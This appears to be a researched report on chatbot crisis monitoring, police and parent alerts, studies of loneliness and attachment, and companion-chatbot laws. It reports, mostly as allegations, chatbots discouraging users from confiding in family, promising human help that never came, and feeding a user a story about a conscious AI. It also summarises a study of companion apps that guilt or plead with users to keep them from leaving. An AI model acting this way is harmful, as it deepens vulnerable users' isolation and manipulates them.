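In February 2026, OpenAI said it had new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health, but it gave no results. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced updates in May to help ChatGPT notice risk that emerges over time.

A comparison like the one Georgetown proposes would not need to put anyone in danger, because no user would see the chatbot's replies. With users' consent, a company could copy their accounts and send the same risky message to each copy, once with all the saved notes, once with only the last week's and once with none. It could do this both at the start of a chat and after several hundred messages, then repeat the whole test with another model. About 290 independent replies in each condition would usually be enough to detect a difference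 as large as the one between 30.0% and 41.1% in the replay test.

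## What monitoring detected and who was told

When a model handles a crisis badly, the company may still reduce the harm if it detects the danger through separate monitoring and brings in another person. There is no public sign that any company did this before the deaths in the sixteen cases.

### From a score to a phone call

A company can set several thresholds for a classifier's risk scores. A low score might bring up a crisis line, while a higher one might switch the user to a more cautious model, end the chat or send it to a human reviewer. The reviewer can dismiss the alarm, ban the account, or recommend telling a parent or the police.

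OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company monitored ChatGPT in April. Trained staff read the conversations that automated tools flagged, along with the surrounding messages. The most worrying cases were investigated further, and OpenAI notified the police if it found "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

OpenAI has treated self-harm differently, saying in August 2025 that it did not refer such cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, according to Briefly's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*. ChatGPT had allegedly told Joshua Enneking, who died that month, that it would pass on only detailed, imminent plans. If the policy was already in force, OpenAI would not have referred his plans to the police, however specific they were.

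### Flags without action

Edelson PC alleges that OpenAI's system flagged 377 of Adam Raine's messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. If OpenAI had sent only the messages above 90% to human reviewers, the reviewers would still have had 23 chances to see that he was in danger.

The last photograph he sent showed preparations for his suicide, yet it allegedly scored 0%. Months of earlier messages made its meaning clear, but a classifier that scores each item separately cannot use them. The complaint alleges that OpenAI could also analyse whole conversations for signs such as growing isolation.

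It is unclear when these scores were produced. The complaint describes them as OpenAI's real-time records, but it attributes the 0% score to the company's Moderation API, a tool that outside developers can also use. The family's lawyers may therefore have run the messages through it after his death. If so, the scores show only that OpenAI could have detected the danger.

Google's systems allegedly flagged 38 of Jonathan Gavalas's messages without restricting his account. It is unclear whether anyone at Google read them.

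Human review can fail too. In a stalking case described by Edelson PC, a woman alleges that her former partner used ChatGPT to generate false psychological reports about her. OpenAI's system had flagged him for "mass casualty weapons", but a human reviewer allegedly restored his account.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five pupils and a staff member at the local secondary school, injured around two dozen other people and killed herself.

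OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, confirmed that an automated system had detected the account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether to refer it to the police. The company decided that it had not seen "credible and imminent planning", so it banned the account without referring it.

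About a dozen employees reviewed the conversations, which described scenarios involving gun violence, and some recommended contacting the Canadian police, according to The Next Web (2026). The company's leaders decided against it. The Next Web credits The Wall Street Journal with first reporting the debate.

The attack came eight months later, so OpenAI may have been right in June that it was not imminent. But requiring imminence is a weakness in the rule, because someone can be dangerous before choosing a date.

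After the ban, Van Rootselaar opened a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who returned, but the company discovered this account only after her name became public. The victims' lawyers allege that she continued the same conversations there.

According to the British Columbia government, OpenAI did not mention its concerns about the shooter's account at a prearranged meeting with provincial officials the day after the shooting, and asked for a contact at the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) a day later, Seek Your Sounds reported. Sam Altman apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police. Premier David Eby called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reported.

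Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman that month, and people who had been at the school filed thirty more complaints on 2 September. In *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, Bond (2026) reported a new allegation that the team under Chris Lehane, who oversees the company's public relations, had overruled the safety staff. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said it was "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision. The complaint Bond quotes makes the claim "on information and belief", meaning the plaintiff believes it but does not claim to know it first-hand.

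British Columbia filed its own suit on 21 September, arguing that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". Whether a call could have done so depends on what the police would have found in June 2025 and what the law would have let them do. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants the families' cases heard in Canada, partly because they involve local policing, mental health treatment and gun regulation. The company may later argue that those institutions also had chances to intervene.

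No court has tested any of these claims. The conversations remain secret, and OpenAI refused to give them to the province. Without them, outsiders cannot judge whether the company applied its threshold reasonably, or whether ChatGPT's replies made Van Rootselaar more dangerous.

OpenAI later relaxed its criteria for calling the police, so a user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary conceded that under the new criteria OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025. The monitoring had therefore found enough to justify a call by the later standard, but OpenAI didn't make one because of its earlier criteria. The company also promised a direct contact with Canadian police, better detection of banned users and regular reviews of its automated thresholds.

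### A referral that led to an arrest

In another case, OpenAI did report a user to the FBI, after automated monitoring flagged his chats and human reviewers read them, according to Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026). Starting in March 2026, the user, a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida, told ChatGPT that he planned to kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month and described where he would wait for her.

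Federal agents gave two months of his messages to the local sheriff's office, which checked on the woman and found that she had kept many threatening messages from him. Police arrested him in May. ifeng's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026) reported that he pleaded guilty to three charges in August and received eight years' probation. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) reported that he had told ChatGPT he had bought guns, but that his lawyer said he owned none.

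He had named a target, a place and a deadline, so the chats would probably also have met OpenAI's older criteria. The police had his messages to the woman as independent evidence. But the file they received contained only his side of the ChatGPT conversations, so they could not tell from it whether the chatbot had discouraged him.

The table shows how far the response went in the cases with some public information.

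| Case | Last known step | What did not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Setzer and Peralta | None; the app had no crisis notice | Crisis resources or an alert to parents (alleged) |
| Raine | Flags (alleged) and crisis-line messages | An end to the conversation or an alert to his parents |
| Shamblin | Crisis-line messages | The human ChatGPT had promised |
| Enneking | A description of police referral (alleged) | Any visit by the police |
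| Gavalas | Flags (alleged) and crisis-line messages | A restriction on his account (alleged) |
| Emma, who survived | A warning from separate school software | Prompt delivery; the counsellor it went to had left |
| Stalking case | Flag and human review (alleged) | A lasting ban (alleged) |
| Tumbler Ridge | Flag, human review and ban | A call to the police |
| Florida threats | Flag, human review, report to the FBI and arrest | No missing step known |

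### Why most alarms can be false

According to OpenAI documentation cited in the Raine complaint, the company's self-harm detection is up to 99.8% accurate. Even at that accuracy, most of the people flagged would not be in immediate danger, because immediate danger is rare.

Suppose that 100 of every million users are in immediate danger in a given week. That rate is an assumption. Suppose also that the classifier flags 99.8% of them and wrongly flags 0.2% of everyone else:

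people in danger flagged = 100 × 0.998 ≈ 100

false alarms = 999,900 × 0.002 ≈ 2,000

Of about 2,100 flagged users, only 100, or roughly one in 21, would be in danger. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more people in danger. In the second row, the stricter threshold is assumed to catch 70% of those in danger and wrongly flag 0.01% of the rest.

| Threshold | In danger and flagged | In danger and missed | False alarms | Share of flagged users in danger |
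|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 | 0 | 2,000 | 5% |
| High | 70 | 30 | 100 | 41% |

Among 1.2 billion weekly users, the low threshold would flag about 2.5 million people a week. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each, OpenAI would need more than 5,000 full-time reviewers. Planned killings are much rarer than suicidal crises. If one user in a million were planning a killing, the same error rate would produce about 2,000 false alarms for each real case.

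These figures help explain why companies hesitate to call the police. OpenAI has argued that too many referrals could distress young people if officers turned up unannounced, according to Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*.

False alarms are a weaker reason for doing nothing than for not calling the police. Showing a crisis line to 2,000 people who don't need it does little harm, so a company can set a low threshold for showing one and a high threshold for contacting the police. A person with hundreds of flags is also much more likely to be in danger than a person with one. False alarms from a classifier do not explain the decision about Van Rootselaar, because employees had already read her conversations.

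OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. In *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, Rijo (2026) notes that the company gave no baseline for comparison. That is about one referral for every six million weekly users. The total does not show how many referrals were justified or how many dangerous users the company missed. OpenAI plans to publish regular safety reports from early 2027, which would be more useful if they included what the police found.

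### Alerts to parents and trusted contacts

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. Parents can link their account to their teenager's and change the teenager's settings, but cannot read the conversations. If automated monitoring and human reviewers detect signs of acute distress, OpenAI may notify the parent by email, text message or push notification.

Notifying parents through linked accounts could have addressed the central problem in Raine's case, which was that his parents did not know what he was telling ChatGPT. But this works only if the family links the accounts and the teenager keeps using the linked one. Sewell Setzer, for example, created a new Character.AI account after his parents took his phone away.

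Age prediction software estimates a user's age, so it can cover teenagers whose parents never set anything up. In October 2026 OpenAI said it was working to give users it predicts are under 18 less information that could help with violence, even if their chats show no violent intent, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). Wrong predictions can leave some teenagers with adult settings and restrict some adults.

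For adults, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced an optional feature in May. It works as follows:

1. The user nominates one adult, who has a week to accept.
2. If monitoring detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them.
3. A small team of trained reviewers checks the case, aiming to do so within an hour.
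4. If they agree that it is serious, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up. It does not include any of the chat.

Zane Shamblin's last conversation lasted about four and a half hours, so an alert within an hour might have reached somebody in time. But he had stopped answering his parents' calls, and a person withdrawing from others may never nominate a contact, or may remove one. The feature also covers only self-harm, so it would not have warned Suzanne Adams about her son.

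OpenAI also announced in October that it was developing automated ways to intervene when a user becomes fixated on violence, including ending the chat. The Raines want a similar cut-off for conversations about self-harm, but OpenAI has resisted this.

The Youth AI Safety Institute's mixed results for ChatGPT for Teens concern the chatbot's responses to prompts. Researchers could test the alerts by linking test accounts, sending the same scripted messages from each, and recording how many notifications arrived and how long they took. They would also need to include harmless conversations about sad songs or crime novels to count false alarms.

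### Privacy and the fear of being reported

People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else, partly because they expect privacy. Huxiu raises the concern that users who fear being reported will censor themselves, making those who need help harder to find. Sophie Rottenberg told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but hid them from her therapist. If she had expected ChatGPT to alert someone, she might have hidden them from it too. But because her therapist didn't know about them, her therapist could not respond to the danger.

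A false alert can also do harm. OECD's *OpenAI Develops ChatGPT Feature to Alert Trusted Contacts During Mental Health Crises* (2026) lists privacy breaches and distress among the possible results. Trusted Contact reduces these risks by letting the user choose the recipient and leaving the conversation out of the alert. A police referral offers neither protection, which is a good reason to reserve it for more serious cases.

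People also disagree over who should set the threshold. Huxiu notes that US law lets companies disclose user data voluntarily in an emergency but sets no specific safety standard for doing so. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) found that Anthropic had reported two users to the police within six weeks without publishing a threshold for either decision. Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, told Bond that the only people examining these safety systems also profit from them. He criticised letting companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats.

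A legal duty to report would leave executives less discretion. But companies penalized for missing a threat would probably lower their reporting thresholds, and most of the extra reports would be false alarms. Making companies liable only for dangers their staff had seen could reduce reporting, because it would give them a reason to review fewer conversations.

OpenAI could study whether alerts make people stop confiding by offering Trusted Contact to randomly chosen groups at different times and comparing how often people in each group mention suicide. A drop could mean that people were hiding their thoughts or that they were getting help elsewhere. Asking a sample of users in each group would help to tell which.

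## Isolation, attachment and hours of use

The complaints do not distinguish between four meanings of "isolation", each of which needs different evidence: loneliness before someone started using a chatbot, withdrawal from others during use, replies that discouraged contact with other people, and the privacy of a chat that nobody else sees.

| What happened | Example from the cases | Evidence that would show it |
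|---|---|---|
| Loneliness before use | Pierre had reportedly withdrawn from his family before he found Eliza | Messages, calls and health records from before the first chat |
| Withdrawal during use | Setzer left his basketball team (alleged) | Dated records of contact with others, set against hours of use |
| Discouragement by the chatbot | ChatGPT called it wise for Raine not to open up to his mother (alleged) | Full logs, including replies that encouraged contact |
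| Privacy | Habib's family knew he used ChatGPT but not how the chats had changed (alleged) | What relatives, friends and clinicians knew, and when |

It also matters whether the user had already withdrawn from family when the chatbot encouraged it. Zane Shamblin had stopped answering his parents' calls before ChatGPT praised him for leaving one unanswered, so that reply may have prolonged his withdrawal but did not start it. Adam Raine was still deciding whether to confide in his family when ChatGPT allegedly advised against it.

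Privacy can be dangerous even for someone with plenty of friends, so studies that measure only loneliness will miss this risk. Privacy is also part of what attracts people to chatbots. *Tool or Companion?* cites surveys from several countries that link attachment to chatbots with a sense of privacy and freedom from judgment. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) opens with a teenager who tells a chatbot at 2 a.m. what feels impossible to tell another person.

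### Relief in the short term

Chatbots can make people feel less lonely, at least for a while. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, randomly assigned people to spend 15 minutes in different ways and measured their loneliness before and after. Some of the people talking to a chatbot thought it was human because the researchers had told them so.

| Activity | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
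|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talking to a chatbot they believed was human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Talking to another person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Using YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 (not significant) |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

In a second experiment, 314 people spent 15 minutes a day for a week talking to a friendly chatbot with a memory. Their loneliness scores averaged 36.6 before a session and 30.7 after it. Loneliness fell during sessions, but these averages could also arise if everyone's loneliness had returned by the next morning.

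*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a study in which people texted either an AI companion or a randomly chosen person every day. Loneliness fell more among those who texted a person. The people in that group had met briefly beforehand, which may have helped them.

### A month with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial, run at the MIT Media Lab with OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 adults to use GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

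Among people who used the chatbot for the same amount of time, both voice groups ended the month slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on it than the text group. These advantages faded with heavier use. Personal topics left people slightly lonelier than free conversation did, but less dependent. The trial therefore gives little support to the idea that voice is harmful in general, though Jonathan Gavalas's family alleges that it harmed him.

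However, if voice does harm by keeping people talking, comparing only people with equal use will hide some of that harm. People with the expressive voice used the chatbot for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for people with text.

People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the trial lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for how participants had scored at the start. But participants chose their own hours, so the extra use may not have caused these differences. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using one at all made people more or less lonely. The heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day, compared with the 3.7 hours a day that Raine's family alleges for March 2025.

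In a companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations and surveyed 4,076 users. A small group of users produced a disproportionate share of the emotional content, so an average over all users could look harmless even if a few were in serious trouble.

In a separate sample, most kinds of emotional content appeared three to ten times as often in voice chats as in text. Voice may not be the cause, because people who want an emotional conversation may prefer to speak. Randomly assigning people to voice or text removes that difference in preference between the groups.

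### Which comes first?

The same problem affects any link between heavy use and loneliness. Suppose 300 of 1,000 users are lonely before they start, and chatbots have no effect on loneliness. If 30% of the lonely users and 10% of the others become heavy users, 90 of the 160 heavy users will be lonely. That is 56% of heavy users, compared with 25% of light users.

Measuring loneliness at the start of a study helps, but it does not account for the effects of later events. Someone whose partner leaves in the second week may become lonelier and also talk to the chatbot more.

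For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Folk and Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. Using chatbots more for company predicted more loneliness later, as measured by a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, less connected people went on to use chatbots more, but use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. Folk and Dunn call the analysis exploratory and urge caution.

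Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used it intensively at the start tended to still do so at follow-up. Those who used it most at follow-up spent less time with others in person, and people with less in-person contact had lower well-being. This indirect link between use and well-being was statistically clear but small, at about 0.02 standard deviations. Because the second survey measured use, contact and well-being at the same time, it cannot show whether using the chatbot reduced time with friends or people turned to it because they already had less.

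Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with few social ties who sought emotional support from AI companions. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that Replika users' Reddit posts showed more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of comparison groups. But in interviews for the Aalto study, users said they had often turned to companions when they were lonely, grieving or going through a break-up, which could explain some of the difference.

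### Taking the chatbot away

The best evidence on whether AI use causes isolation comes from *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an experiment in which researchers paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants. Participants were randomly assigned to stop for either 14 days or one day, and software blocked more than thirty assistants.

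Loneliness fell 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The group also saw more people in person. Mood and broader well-being did not change significantly. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, though only 442 people answered that survey.

Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and some said they had started asking friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would normally have asked ChatGPT. A chatbot may therefore displace human contact even when users don't treat it as a friend.

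The experiment also gives reason to look beyond hours of use, because people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more from stopping, while people who had used it for more minutes a day did not. Zhao and colleagues suggest that asking a chatbot first becomes routine over time.

These were paid volunteers who knew when they would get their assistants back, so the result does not mean that suddenly taking a companion away from a distressed teenager is safe. In *"Death" of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) studied Reddit posts about losing a companion and found that users expressed more closure when they had ended the relationship themselves. Some described Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors as "absolute hell". People who post about a loss are probably among the most upset, but their accounts suggest that companies should warn users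 before removing a companion and let them say goodbye.

### What makes people attached

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether a chatbot's manner can create attachment. They changed one model's warmth directly by adding a fixed pattern of numbers, called a steering vector, to its internal activity:

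new activity = old activity + λ × steering vector

At λ = +1 the model was very warm, talked about its feelings and claimed experiences of its own. At λ = −1 it was cold and formal. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults each to one of five versions between these extremes, and asked them to talk to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

People with the warm versions felt sadder when conversations ended than people with the cold ones, and had a stronger desire for AI companionship in future, both by about 6 points on 100-point scales. They also liked the chatbot more at first, but the difference shrank over the month. Their emotional and social health was no better or worse.

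About 23% of all participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern the researchers compare to early dependency. Warm versions of the chatbot produced one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people who used them, or one for every 11 when people also discussed personal matters. Moderate warmth created more attachment than extreme warmth, and the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to the level that created the most.

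Memory made no difference to most measures of attachment, although participants could easily tell whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Warm versions even seemed more personalised to people whose chatbot had no memory. These results weaken the complaints' claim that memory fosters dependency, but four weeks of short chats may be too little for memory to have an effect. Memory can still do harm in other ways, such as making replies more sycophantic.

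### When users say goodbye

Some companion apps discourage users from ending a conversation. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o chat briefly with six apps and then say goodbye, 200 times on each. They counted the replies that discouraged the user from leaving, for instance by expressing hurt or hinting at a secret.

PolyBuzz did this in 59% of farewells, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.AI in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. The average across these five apps was 37.4%. The wellness app Flourish never did it. Chai had the lowest rate of the five even though it had openly trained its chatbots for longer conversations, so an app can pursue engagement without often pressing users to stay when they say goodbye.

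The researchers then tested such replies on 1,161 adults, who each talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes before saying goodbye. Participants could leave at that point or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the farewell | Average extra seconds | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 16 | 0.2 |
| A hint that it had one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 |
| Role-play of grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 |
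| A complaint that the user had not answered | 55 | 1.5 |
| Surprise that the user was leaving so soon | 43 | 1.0 |
| A plea that it needed the user | 42 | 0.9 |

Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, and anger explained some of the extra messages after the other replies. Enjoyment explained neither. In a sample of people who kept typing, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

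An extra minute cannot explain months of heavy use. But the participants had only just met the chatbot, so the experiment is weak evidence of how someone who believes it loves them would respond. In real conversations, the people who had sent the most messages were also the most likely to say goodbye, which would expose them to these replies more often. It is unclear whether the companies intended any of this.

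### Users who say a chatbot kept them alive

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a survey in which 3% of Replika users said the app had helped prevent them from killing themselves. Such reports deserve weight because only the users know what they were thinking at the time, and a chatbot is available when friends and clinics are not. Hero's replies to Juliana Peralta, which asked her to stop and keep her therapy appointment, might have helped somebody else.

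Other users describe smaller benefits. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), Character.AI users say chatbots eased their loneliness and depression, and one valued not feeling judged. *Can’t help falling in love… with a bot?* analyses YouTube comments from people who defended their companions. Some described relationships they felt unable to leave safely, or isolation after moving to another country. Without a chatbot, these people may have had nobody to talk to.

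The 3% figure still cannot show how many deaths chatbots prevented. The users might have survived anyway or found help elsewhere, and nobody can survey those who died. Lawsuits have the opposite bias because most of them follow a death. Both sources can be accurate about individuals, and one product could save some users and endanger others.

A stronger test would be to randomly offer a carefully supervised chatbot to some people waiting for therapy, give everyone the usual crisis support, and compare suicide attempts between the two groups. The trial would need many participants because attempts are uncommon even among people at risk.

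### New York's law and California's SB 243

New York and California have passed laws on companion chatbots that require reminders and a plan for suicidal users. Carpenter Wellington's *New State AI Companion Chatbot Laws Impose Safety Standards* dates New York's law to November 2025 and California's to January 2026. The table follows the legal texts in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) and the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), or SB 243.

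| Rule | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the chatbot is not human | All users, when they start, at most once a day | Users whom the product could reasonably mislead, and all known minors |
| Reminder every three hours | All users: it is not human | Known minors only: take a break, and it is not human |
| Suicide and self-harm | Detect signs in users' messages and refer them to a crisis service | Prevent harmful content, refer users to a crisis service and publish the protocol |
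| Enforcement | Attorney general; up to $15,000 a day | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |

From July 2027, companies must also report to California how many crisis referral notices they showed users in the previous year. These figures won't measure how many people the notices helped.

It is uncertain how far either law covers general assistants. New York's law covers only products that remember users, ask unprompted questions about emotions and sustain personal conversations. It also exempts systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help, and OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT is one of these. California exempts chatbots used *only* for such purposes, so ChatGPT seems more likely to fall under its law.

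California's three-hour reminder will reach few people. According to OpenAI, fewer than 2% of teenage ChatGPT users use it for more than three hours at a stretch. Raine's alleged 3.7 hours a day might not have triggered a reminder if he spread them over several sessions. Shamblin's last conversation was long enough to trigger one, but the requirement would not have covered him because he was an adult.

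An earlier draft of SB 243 went further than the final law. It included reminders for every user, at the start and every three hours, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The draft also limited encouraging people to use the chatbot more. That limit, which is not in the final law, might have covered clingy replies when a user says goodbye.

Later proposals, such as New York's ban on companion chatbots for minors and the federal GUARD Act, rely more on keeping children out.

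### Can a reminder do harm?

Alex Bores, a New York legislator, told Gothamist that people who know they are talking to an AI can still start treating it as human. He argues that a reminder interrupts their growing emotional attachment (*NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*).

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and technology, doubt that it helps to remind people they're talking to a chatbot. Their February 2026 opinion paper argues that people in relationships with chatbots already know this, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. Many confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them or gossip. A reminder could even encourage them to confide more and deepen their attachment.

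They also fear that the notice could hurt users. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) quotes a participant who felt sad to be talking to an AI because she seemed to have nobody else. She already knew it was an AI, so a notice would only have drawn attention to what upset her. Campos-Castillo warns that, in the most extreme case, someone told that a companion is out of reach in this world might think of suicide as a way to join it.

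The experiments give the sceptics some support. In the 15-minute study, people who knew they were talking to a chatbot still became less lonely. Gavalas's case suggests a further problem. Gemini allegedly told him a story about a conscious AI that wanted a body, and the message "I am not human" would have fitted that story. A useful message would have had to say that there was no robot, no mission and no digital world to join.

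The case for a reminder is strongest when the user has been deceived, as Thongbue Wongbandue apparently was when he set out to meet "Big sis Billie".

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo did not test reminders, and they call for research on when to send or withhold them. Researchers could start with low-risk adult volunteers, randomly assign them to receive no reminder, a notice that the chatbot is not human, or a suggestion to take a break, and then compare distress and session length between the groups. California's reminder for minors combines both messages, so researchers could not tell from its results alone which one had worked.
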